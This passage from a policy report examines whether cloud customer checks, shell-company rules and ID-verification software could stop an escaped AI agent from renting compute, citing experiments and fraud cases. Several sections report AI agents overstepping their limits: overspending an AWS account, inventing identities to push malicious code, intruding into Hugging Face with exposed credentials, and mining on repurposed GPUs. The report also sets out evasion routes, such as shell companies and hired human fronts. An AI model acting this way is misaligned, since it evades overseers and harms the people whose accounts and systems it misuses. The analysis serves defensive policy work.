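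If it works as described, the scan shows that a living person approved a particular agent, which a payment card doesn't show. But that person may be dishonest, or may have been paid to scan their palm for someone else, much as people rent out their bank accounts. Confirmation that a "verified human" owns the agent also doesn't provide the owner's name, so a cloud company relying on it would need to know whether the vendor could identify the owner to investigators after an incident.

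Honest owners can still approve requests carelessly, because people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them. In 2022 a hacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one. A palm scan makes it harder for a thief to approve a request on a stolen phone, but it doesn't prevent a tired owner from approving the wrong one.

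Attackers can also steal credentials. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers copied access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a single day on Anthropic's Claude models through AWS's Bedrock service. The keys were valid and belonged to a genuine customer, so a better identity check at sign-up would not have stopped the attack. A thief could misuse a KYA credential stored on an agent's computer in the same way if it works without fresh approval. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage. Asking the owner to approve each large purchase limits it further, but depends on the owner paying attention.

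In a survey by Regula, which sells identity checks, 44% of respondents at cryptocurrency firms reported AI or automation among users going through verification, compared with 31% in other sectors, according to Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*. Regula cautions that automation isn't proof of fraud, because the agent may be filling in the form for a real customer. The survey measured how many firms had noticed automated users, not what share of users were automated.

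### Who is bound by an agent's purchase

When a company's agent rents a server, the contract is between the company and the provider. American law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract between their users even if no human reviewed the terms. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, also protects contracts made by programs if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

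Courts elsewhere have reasoned similarly. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two companies' programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The company that lost money argued that the other side should have recognized the trades as a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended, since the program itself had no knowledge, and they upheld the trades.

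An agent can't be a party to a contract because it isn't a legal person. It can't own money or owe a debt, and nobody can sue it. If an escaped agent rented a server in its own name, the provider would have no counterparty. If it used the name of someone who knew nothing about the purchase, the provider would probably struggle to make that person pay.

This gives providers a good reason not to deal knowingly with an agent that has no principal, but it does much less to stop an agent that a provider mistakes for an ordinary customer. The provider tests the card, starts the server, and may discover that there was no valid contract only when somebody disputes the bill.

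### Bayern's company without members

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that software could get most of the benefits of legal personhood by controlling a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is an American type of company whose owners, called members, have wide freedom to write its rules. A person founds an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. If Bayern is right, the company continues to exist, and can own property and make contracts, with no human in it.

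LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members. The uniform act that many states have used as a model does this after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act doesn't list it among the rules that an agreement may not change. In case a court disagreed, he suggested that two LLCs controlled by the same program could each become the other's only member.

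Lynn LoPucki accepted the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish helps most. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because a company can move to a more permissive jurisdiction and American states often don't know who controls the companies they register.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes and preferred to treat autonomous systems under the law of agency, with a human or company answering for what they do. A court seems more likely to adopt his view, because an operating agreement is an agreement among members, and it would be strange to keep enforcing one after the last member had left. But no court is known to have ruled on a company of this kind.

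A cloud company could avoid the legal question by asking for the customer's beneficial owner, because a memberless LLC could not truthfully name one. Before opening an account for a company, American banks must identify at least one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, so an honest application would fail. The problem would arise sooner in Britain, where every company needs at least one human director.

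Bayern's method also needs a willing human at the start. That makes it more useful to someone who wants to set an agent free than to an agent that has escaped on its own.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The public case closest to an unauthorized purchase happened in May 2026. According to InfoQ, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network, by a deadline. The agent chose a setup of five servers with 48 virtual processors each and launched it repeatedly. A day later the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

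The operator had authorized the agent to use the account, though surely not to spend this much. An identity check would have found a real customer with a working card. The agent also benefited from the account's standing with AWS, since the default limit on a new account would probably have stopped it from starting even one of these servers. The servers had no GPUs, but at $5 per GPU-hour the same money would have paid for an eight-GPU server for almost a week.

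Controls inside the AWS account would have worked better than KYC here. AWS customers can block expensive types of server. They can also set an alert for within minutes of a large server starting, whereas AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old. The operator reportedly concluded that the job needed a better agent next time. DN42's members banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part in their network.

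The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on 11 simplified self-replication tasks. The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organizations during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

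AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' safety filters. It can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. Both developers also pointed to these unusual conditions, as Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

None of the actions that AISI highlights was a purchase. The incident is still relevant to customer checks, because the agent made up people when that seemed useful, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But an online profile is much easier to invent than a passport with a matching face, so the incident doesn't show that the agent could have passed a check like Hetzner's.

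OpenAI's agents obtained computing capacity without permission that month, on their way into Hugging Face. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on Modal Labs, a New York cloud platform for AI work. A Modal customer had left a service open that let anyone on the internet use its capacity, and Modal says nobody breached its own platform. OpenAI said its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only looked at the other two. Relaying traffic and storing data require far less compute than running the model itself.

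The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the Hugging Face case "a clear instance of unauthorized resource acquisition". That is fair, but the agents acquired the resources by intrusion, not by applying to Modal as customers. Modal therefore had no occasion to ask who they were, and its actual customer could have been genuine.

ROME didn't buy the GPUs on which it mined cryptocurrency either. BeInCrypto quotes the researchers' description of the mining as "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity". Mining could in principle help an agent overcome the most obvious barrier to renting a server, which is lack of money. No known report describes ROME spending any proceeds on more compute.

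The lack of a recorded purchase is only weak evidence that no agent has made one. An agent using a stolen card would look like any other card fraudster to the cloud company, which might never learn that no human was involved. If an agent paid with money it had earned, there would be no cardholder to report the charge. But the agents in the known incidents had little reason to buy anything, because ROME was already running on GPUs and OpenAI's agents found capacity that someone had left open to anyone on the internet.

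## Experiments and outcome studies on identity checks

None of the known incidents shows how well a cloud company's sign-up checks would detect a false identity. A brief search of the web and a preprint archive found no published controlled test of those checks using identities known to be false. The closest result was a marketing case study from Arkose Labs, a company that sells fraud prevention. *Cloud Platform Eliminates Cluster Failures and Stops 95% of Fake Account Fraud* claims a reduction of more than 95% at an unnamed cloud platform whose free trial had attracted fraudsters looking for compute. That figure can only include the fake accounts that somebody noticed.

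Better evidence comes from other businesses that have to check identities, mainly banks and the firms that set up companies for customers.

### The shell-company experiments

An AI agent that wanted to hide behind a shell company would first need someone to register one, which many firms do for a fee. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to ensure that the authorities can find out who owns any company. In practice, the firm registering the company has to ask for proof of identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether such firms ask for it in *Global Shell Games*.

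In 2010 and 2011 these three political scientists and their assistants posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and asked what identification they would have to provide. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms were in the United States.

The researchers assigned customer profiles to firms at random, as in a drug trial, so that any difference in the answers would be due to the profile. The "placebo" customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption profile, the customer was a government procurement consultant from a country with a reputation for bribery. In the terrorism profile, the customer worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and was a citizen of a country that people associate with terrorist financing. Other emails offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the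 rules and the penalties for breaking them.

A reply counted as compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. 48% of the replies were noncompliant, and 22% asked for no identification. A later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), breaks the replies down further, though from a slightly lower count of 7,146 emails. About a quarter of the firms that replied asked for certified identification, another quarter asked for something weaker, and slightly more than a quarter turned the customer away.

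The table gives the results for the international sample, which includes only 63 American firms. Percentages are shares of all emails sent.

| Customer profile | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
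| Offer of extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report that the corruption profile lowered compliance as well as the number of replies, which they call alarming. Most of the fall in compliance came from the fall in replies. Among firms that did reply, 34% asked the placebo customer for certified ID, 33% asked the corruption-risk customer and 37% asked the terrorism-risk customer. Some firms evidently ignored customers who looked risky, while those that answered ran much the same check on everyone. Most of the non-replies were unrelated to risk, since 91% of the international firms that had never replied also ignored a harmless follow-up message.

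Of the US firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for a certified document. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one willing to skip identification, but only about 8 in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also reports that among 1,639 firms in 176 countries, those in the rich countries of the OECD complied less than those in developing countries.

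Supervision seems to explain part of this. The United States did not license or regulate formation firms, while several countries that licensed or regulated them had near-perfect records. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut the share of emails to American firms that drew an offer of an anonymous company from 11.1% to 7.6%, but warnings about penalties from FATF made no significant difference in other countries. Firms seem to respond to an authority that could plausibly inspect them. India's rule that cloud companies record validated names may therefore achieve little unless somebody audits the records.

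The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. Refusals rose from 10.5% of emails to 14.5%, but demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and offers that required no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative because the two pools of firms differed, but they found no sign of improvement. Many of the new rules had created public registers of owners that nobody verified; the British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The same paper compares each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with firms' answers in the first experiment. Firms behaved better where laws were stricter, but the laws accounted for only 17% of the variation between jurisdictions.

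No federal law requires American cloud companies to identify ordinary customers, which puts them in roughly the same position as American formation firms in 2010. Cloud companies have more to lose, because an unpaid GPU bill can far exceed a formation firm's small fee, but that is mainly a reason to check the payment card. Staff at formation firms read each email and could ignore it, whereas a cloud company's software answers every application and will turn away a suspicious customer only if the company has programmed it to.

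### Risky companies and their banks

Banks have far more reason to be careful, since regulators have fined some of the largest ones billions of dollars. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to all the world's internationally connected banks and found that they, too, barely distinguished risky companies from harmless ones.

This time the researchers set up real companies and told the banks nothing false about them, but did not mention the study. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' report *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they used twelve companies in places with different reputations. New Zealand and Australia served as the placebo. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and Pakistan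 represented terrorist financing.

*Behavioral Institutionalism*, a conference draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that the researchers sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and received answers to 22.7% of the emails. They also wrote to about 7,000 firms that arrange bank accounts for companies. Some emails stressed the owner's wish for secrecy, and others mentioned the rules. The stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

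Pakistani origin and demands for secrecy led to more refusals. Otherwise the risk profile made almost no difference, and banks that were willing to take a risky company did not examine it more closely than a safe one. The firms that arrange accounts were even less sensitive to risk. A company's turnover had no significant effect either, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly accept risk to gain profitable customers. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to distinguish much more between companies.

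About a third of the banks' requests for identification did not specify that the document had to belong to the company's owner. A bank that accepts a hired representative's passport has verified a real person without learning who controls the company. This gap matters for AI agents because an agent behind a company could have a real person represent it. A cloud company that copied ordinary bank practice without requiring the owner's identification would have the same weakness.

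Findley and colleagues think banks apply a standard procedure, or script, to every applicant because judging each one individually is hard to organize. Cloud sign-up is a script almost by definition, so an agent that completes the form correctly will get the same treatment as anyone else. But to examine some customers more closely, a cloud company can change its software once, while a bank has to retrain employees in many branches. The cloud company could, for example, require proof of ownership from every new business customer who asks for GPUs. That check would not depend on anyone spotting risky applicants, which banks did badly.

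The study is limited because a bank that answers an email has not yet opened an account and might ask harder questions later. The 77% of emails that received no answer are also hard to interpret, although roughly 75% of banks had ignored a harmless message sent beforehand. Other evidence supports the study's findings, however. The draft cites a 2011 survey in which the British regulator found that over half of banks had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers, excusing some of these customers as "very nice".

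Cloud companies face weaker legal penalties than banks, so there is little reason to expect them to check identities better than banks do voluntarily. They could investigate their few largest customers as closely as Heim and colleagues suggest, but they could not do this for everyone who rents a single server.

### Can software recognize a fake?

Findley and colleagues recorded only what firms asked for and did not submit forged documents, so their study does not show whether firms would detect a false passport. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested the software that many companies use to detect false documents, in a program called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The program ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* by Microblink, one of the vendors that took part.

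The program covered the same three steps as the software Hetzner adopted: checking the document for forgery, matching a selfie to it, and confirming that a real person is in front of the camera (the liveness check). A vendor can usually reduce wrongful rejections by letting through more fakes, or the reverse.

Document checks did worst. DHS tested seven products on genuine American identity documents and on forgeries from an investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many forgeries to meet the minimum standard and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one product met the minimum on both measures.

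Face matching went much better. Of 16 products, ten met all the minimum standards and five also met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But three products failed to match more than half of the genuine users. Impostors who were demographically similar to the real owner fooled the median product 11 times as often as impostors in general. The tests involved 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

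DHS tested six "active" liveness products, which ask the user to do something, and twelve "passive" ones, which don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active products and only one of the passive ones stopped enough attacks to meet the minimum.

The table shows some individual results. Paravision supplied its own figures for face matching.

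| Check | Product | Genuine cases rejected | False cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Incode | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Document | Unnamed product 4 | Over 97% | Over 10% |
| Face match | Paravision | Under 0.08% | Under 0.01% |
| Liveness, passive | Paravision | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Liveness, active | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Liveness, active | Unnamed product 2 | About 6% | 0% |

The unnamed document product rejected nearly every honest applicant and still accepted more than a tenth of the forgeries, so a strict check is not necessarily a secure one. A company eager for customers might prefer Incode's result, which Biometric Update also reports. Suppose a hosting company receives 5,000 applications a month, 50 of them with forged documents. At Incode's error rates, the software would wrongly reject about 30 honest customers, who would complain, and accept about 7 forgeries, which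 the company might never discover.

Multiplying these rates does not give the chance of beating all three checks. A human fraudster has a real face to show, so the document check, which is the weakest of the three, may be the main obstacle. An escaped agent must also pass the face matching and liveness checks, unless it recruits a human. A provider worried mainly about agents should therefore care more about the quality of its liveness check than a provider worried only about stolen cards should.

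The DHS results probably overstate how well the software would work for a cloud company, because DHS used American documents, while a company such as Hetzner has to check documents from all over the world. However, a provider can combine the software with human reviewers and payment records, and can close an account if it learns of a mistake. DHS did not measure how much these additions help.

AI-generated images are a bigger uncertainty. Biometric Update's accounts give no separate error rates for them, so the liveness figures can't show how well the products resist generated faces. Its report on the document tests mentions a 2025 academic competition in which faked identity cards remained difficult to detect, but does not separate generated images from other kinds. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detection software on AI-generated media that had circulated online.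 On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored about 45% lower on images, and 50% lower on video, than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, and the test used mostly pictures and clips from social media, not selfies taken for an identity check. Even so, the result suggests that software that performs well on older fakes can do badly on new ones. Providers would need somebody other than the vendor to retest their checks regularly.

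### Does financial KYC reduce crime?

Bank checks this uneven should catch little criminal money, and the usual estimates suggest that they do. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) estimates that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. *Does Crime Still Pay?* (Europol, 2016) gives somewhat higher figures for the European Union, where authorities froze about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%.

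Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs businesses more than a hundred times the amount recovered. Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate". In 2021 FATF's president complained that most banks and supervisors "take a basic tick-box approach".

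Interception rates are a poor guide to the value of the rules, though. The amount of criminal money in the world is a rough guess, so any percentage of it is rough too. More importantly, seizure totals don't count the people who never tried to open an account because they expected questions. If the rules deterred every would-be launderer, authorities would seize nothing and the policy would look like a failure. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley and colleagues object that seizure totals also give little idea of how many violations go undetected.

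Records are also useful in themselves. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that 72% of the staff had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This suggests that investigators do read the reports, although the Cato Institute's comparison of millions of filings with 275 tax investigations might give the opposite impression. But the survey doesn't show how many of those investigations would have failed without the reports. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because that would require a comparison with similar places or periods in which banks did not ask for identification. Defenders of KYC are right that a low interception rate doesn't prove the rules have failed, but that isn't evidence that the rules are worth their cost.

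Deterrence would work differently for compute. The threat of prison would not directly deter an escaped agent. It could do much to deter someone from lending the agent a name or a company, but only if doing so is illegal and prosecutors can trace it. A fraudster who sends an agent to rent servers is in much the same position as any other fraudster, so whatever deterrence exists in banking should apply there too.

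Records may be more useful for compute than for money, because an agent that rented a server six months ago may still be running on it when investigators look. Cloud companies can also verify their users continuously, as *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out, so even a mediocre check can accomplish something if the provider repeats it. If each monthly review had a 10% chance of exposing a false customer, the chance of surviving twelve of them would be

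0.9¹² ≈ 0.28,

so about 72% of false customers would lose their accounts within a year. This assumes that each review is a fresh chance to find the problem. A forged passport that fooled the software in January will probably fool the same software in February, so the reviews need to look at something new, such as a change in how the customer pays or what the servers are doing. And a month may be long enough for an agent to copy itself to another provider.

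## Court cases and investigations involving shell companies and false accounts

Court records show how customer checks performed against deliberate deception. The customers in all the cases below were human, so the cases are only indirect evidence about AI agents. But they provide details that the experiments could not, including how much compute a fraudulent customer obtained and how long it took for anyone to stop them.

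### Two customers who didn't pay

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, used Photoshop to forge American driving licenses and offered them on a dark-web forum. According to The Star (2022), the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and card details of 70 people in return. One was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games. Ho got into Merrill's American Express account, replaced its email address with a similar one, and opened an AWS account in Merrill's name. Between November 2017 and January 2018 he charged about $5.2 million of computing to the card, in at least 40 purchases, and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. He obtained about $250,000 more from Google in Merrill's name.

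The name and the card were genuine, so a check on either would have found nothing wrong. Ho still had to get past the limits cloud companies set on new accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, he used fake email accounts to trick the providers into giving him more processing power and letting him pay later. AWS kept serving him after he left a $1.8 million bill unpaid, and he was briefly one of its largest users of data. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, though the providers later refunded the money.

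Ho then tried again with another man's details and got only $21 worth of service from AWS. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison in June 2022, on charges that also included drug use. Asking for a copy of an identity document might have done little to stop him, since he was already forging them. A selfie check like Hetzner's would have been harder to pass, because his face would have had to match Merrill's.

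Charles Parks, of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers from January to August 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He opened accounts under various names, some of them with email addresses from two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 simultaneous students, but no such business existed, and he was mining cryptocurrency. The Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) adds that the providers let him defer payment and that he deflected their questions about his usage and debts. Data Center Dynamics reports losses of $2.5 million at a company in Seattle and more than $969,000 at one in Redmond,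 and infers that the companies were Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft.

One of the providers cut Parks off. He had opened five accounts there, and according to The Record, prosecutors said he twice began using a new account within a day of losing the previous one for nonpayment and fraud. If the provider had asked on the first day who owned CP3O LLC, it would have learned only that Parks did, and he had no reason to look suspicious. Asking after the first suspension would have been much more useful, because the provider could have compared the new account's owner with the old one's. Authorities arrested Parks in April 2024. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

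At $5 per GPU-hour, $3.5 million would rent 15 eight-GPU servers for eight months. That is far more than a single agent needs, but only a twentieth of Egan and Heim's threshold.

Ho and Parks both got past the limits on new accounts by writing to people with a plausible story, which suggests those limits are less secure than they appear. An AI agent can do the same. A new customer who asks for one GPU server needs a much smaller exception than Ho and Parks did, so the provider may have even less reason to question the story.

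Neither scheme would have been profitable if Parks and Ho had paid for the computing. Parks mined a little over $970,000, according to SecurityWeek, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. Ho sold 203 units of the cryptocurrency Ether for about S$350,000. At that price, all 1,470 units he mined would have been worth S$2.5 million, a third of the value of the computing he used. An agent that paid for servers and mined on them would soon run out of money. It could no longer mine Ether, because the Ethereum network abandoned mining in September 2022.

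### Front companies that bought chips

Sellers can't send advanced AI chips to China without a license, so smugglers need a company in another country that appears to be the real customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table lists five prosecutions from 2025 and 2026. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty, but the other rows describe allegations from the charges.

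| Company that placed the orders | Hardware | Value | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | H100 and H200 GPUs | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 GPUs exported, two later exports stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | September 2023 to November 2025 | Indictment, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other chips | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | Arrests, August 2025 |
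| An unnamed company in Southeast Asia | Servers with restricted GPUs | About $2.5 billion | 2024 to 2025 | Indictment, March 2026 |
| Two companies in Thailand | 1,250 servers sought, none obtained | About $170 million for the first 750 | Orders in October 2023 and April 2024 | Charges, March 2026 |

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global. The U.S. Department of Justice total for his case includes both chips he exported and chips he tried to export. According to The Wire China, he told Lenovo that an AI company in Thailand would use a $55.6 million order of 2,400 GPUs. Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split the order into three transactions. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents detained the chips when he tried to export them through Atlanta, and he switched to a network of warehouses around New York. Officials quoted by KEDT (2025) said that more than $50 million in wire transfers traced back to China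 had paid for the scheme. Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that the same investigation led to charges against the head of an IT company in Virginia and the owner of a technology company in New York. All three men had real American companies, so checking the business register would not have raised suspicion.

Janford Realtor, a company owned by two of the defendants, never took part in a real-estate deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The two owners allegedly sent the GPUs through Malaysia and Thailand. Fortune (2025) reports that the group found buyers in China first and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. A supplier should question a realtor that orders data-center GPUs, but a third defendant's electronics company supplied GPUs to the group, and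 if the allegations are true, he already knew why a realtor was ordering them.

In the case against ALX Solutions, the company's recent founding was also an obvious warning sign. Freifeld reports that the two defendants' company was founded shortly after the export controls began and made more than 20 shipments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes exports worth tens of millions of dollars. A seller could have looked up the company's age in minutes, although many honest companies are also new.

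The $2.5 billion case is by far the largest. Two of the three defendants worked for the server manufacturer, one as a co-founder and board member, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order the servers and send them on to China in unmarked boxes, and gave the manufacturer's compliance team false documents. For inspections, they staged thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. TechRadar identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and reports an allegation that the auditor was away at entertainment paid for by the buyer and received photographs and videos of the replicas. The Commerce Department later told Supermicro about the diversion and put a hold on the buyer's shipments after a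 second inspection. The buyer was a real company whose executives did place the orders, so the manufacturer could not have caught the scheme by verifying the buyer's identity and needed to find out where the servers were.

In the Thai case, simple checks worked without special technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, one defendant ordered 750 servers for a Thai company, certified that they were not going to China and paid more than $20 million toward the price. He then asked the seller to copy his two partners on an email about a compliance review. The seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email, which it called "odd". The chipmaker tried to verify that the Thai company was the end user and couldn't. The sale fell through, as did a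 second one in another Thai company's name.

### Megaspeed

Authorities have announced no charges in the Megaspeed investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. Sending the chips to China required a license, but renting them to Chinese customers from a data center in Malaysia was generally lawful at the time. The Associated Press describes such rentals as Megaspeed's business.

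Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported didn't match the capacity of the data centers it disclosed. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation in late 2025. They also report that lawmakers have criticized Commerce for acting slowly, which a Commerce spokesman disputes.

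Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer without public notice. Other sellers that relied on the government's list would have found nothing against Megaspeed during those months. The listing names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

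Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the Megaspeed listing will have little effect because it lacks a designation that extends such bans to chips made abroad, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* and the Commerce Department both say that another export rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. This seems right for advanced GPUs, so McGuire's objection matters mainly for less advanced hardware.

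### INF Tech and the lawful intermediary

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips without buying any. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish-language article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting from autumn 2025, describes 32 Nvidia GB200 systems in Indonesia and a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

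Nobody in this account used a false name. As companies then understood the rules, the arrangement was lawful because chips for an Indonesian company did not need a license and renting them out did not count as exporting them. It would have been unlawful to ship the chips on to China, or to supply them knowing that the tenant would use them for weapons work, but the account contains no allegation of either. Even a perfect identity check would only have confirmed what the operator already knew, that its customer was a Chinese AI company.

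The legal position is less clear now that BIS has reinterpreted its October 2023 control. Under that reading, the chips may have needed a license if INF Tech took more than half of the data center's capacity, and the order of events would make it harder to argue that they were not for INF Tech. A new deal of this size would need a license under the November 2026 rule, since 2,300 chips would be three times the limit even if they were only as fast as H100s. Telepolis.pl relays similar reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. Senator Maria Cantwell cited those reports when she criticized Commerce for leaving the route open, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

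### Who has to report a company's owners

Egan and Heim had hoped that a new federal register would help expose shell companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required most companies formed in the United States, and foreign companies registered to do business there, to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. A company had to give each beneficial owner's name, date of birth and address, along with an image of an identity document. Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report.

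Businesses challenged the Corporate Transparency Act in court. A federal judge in Alabama ruled in March 2024 that the act exceeded Congress's powers, and one in Texas blocked it nationwide that December. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, but the Treasury then abandoned most of the reporting requirements. On 2 March 2025 it said it would not penalize American citizens or domestic companies for failing to report. On 21 March FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered in a US state must still report, but they don't have to name owners who are US persons.

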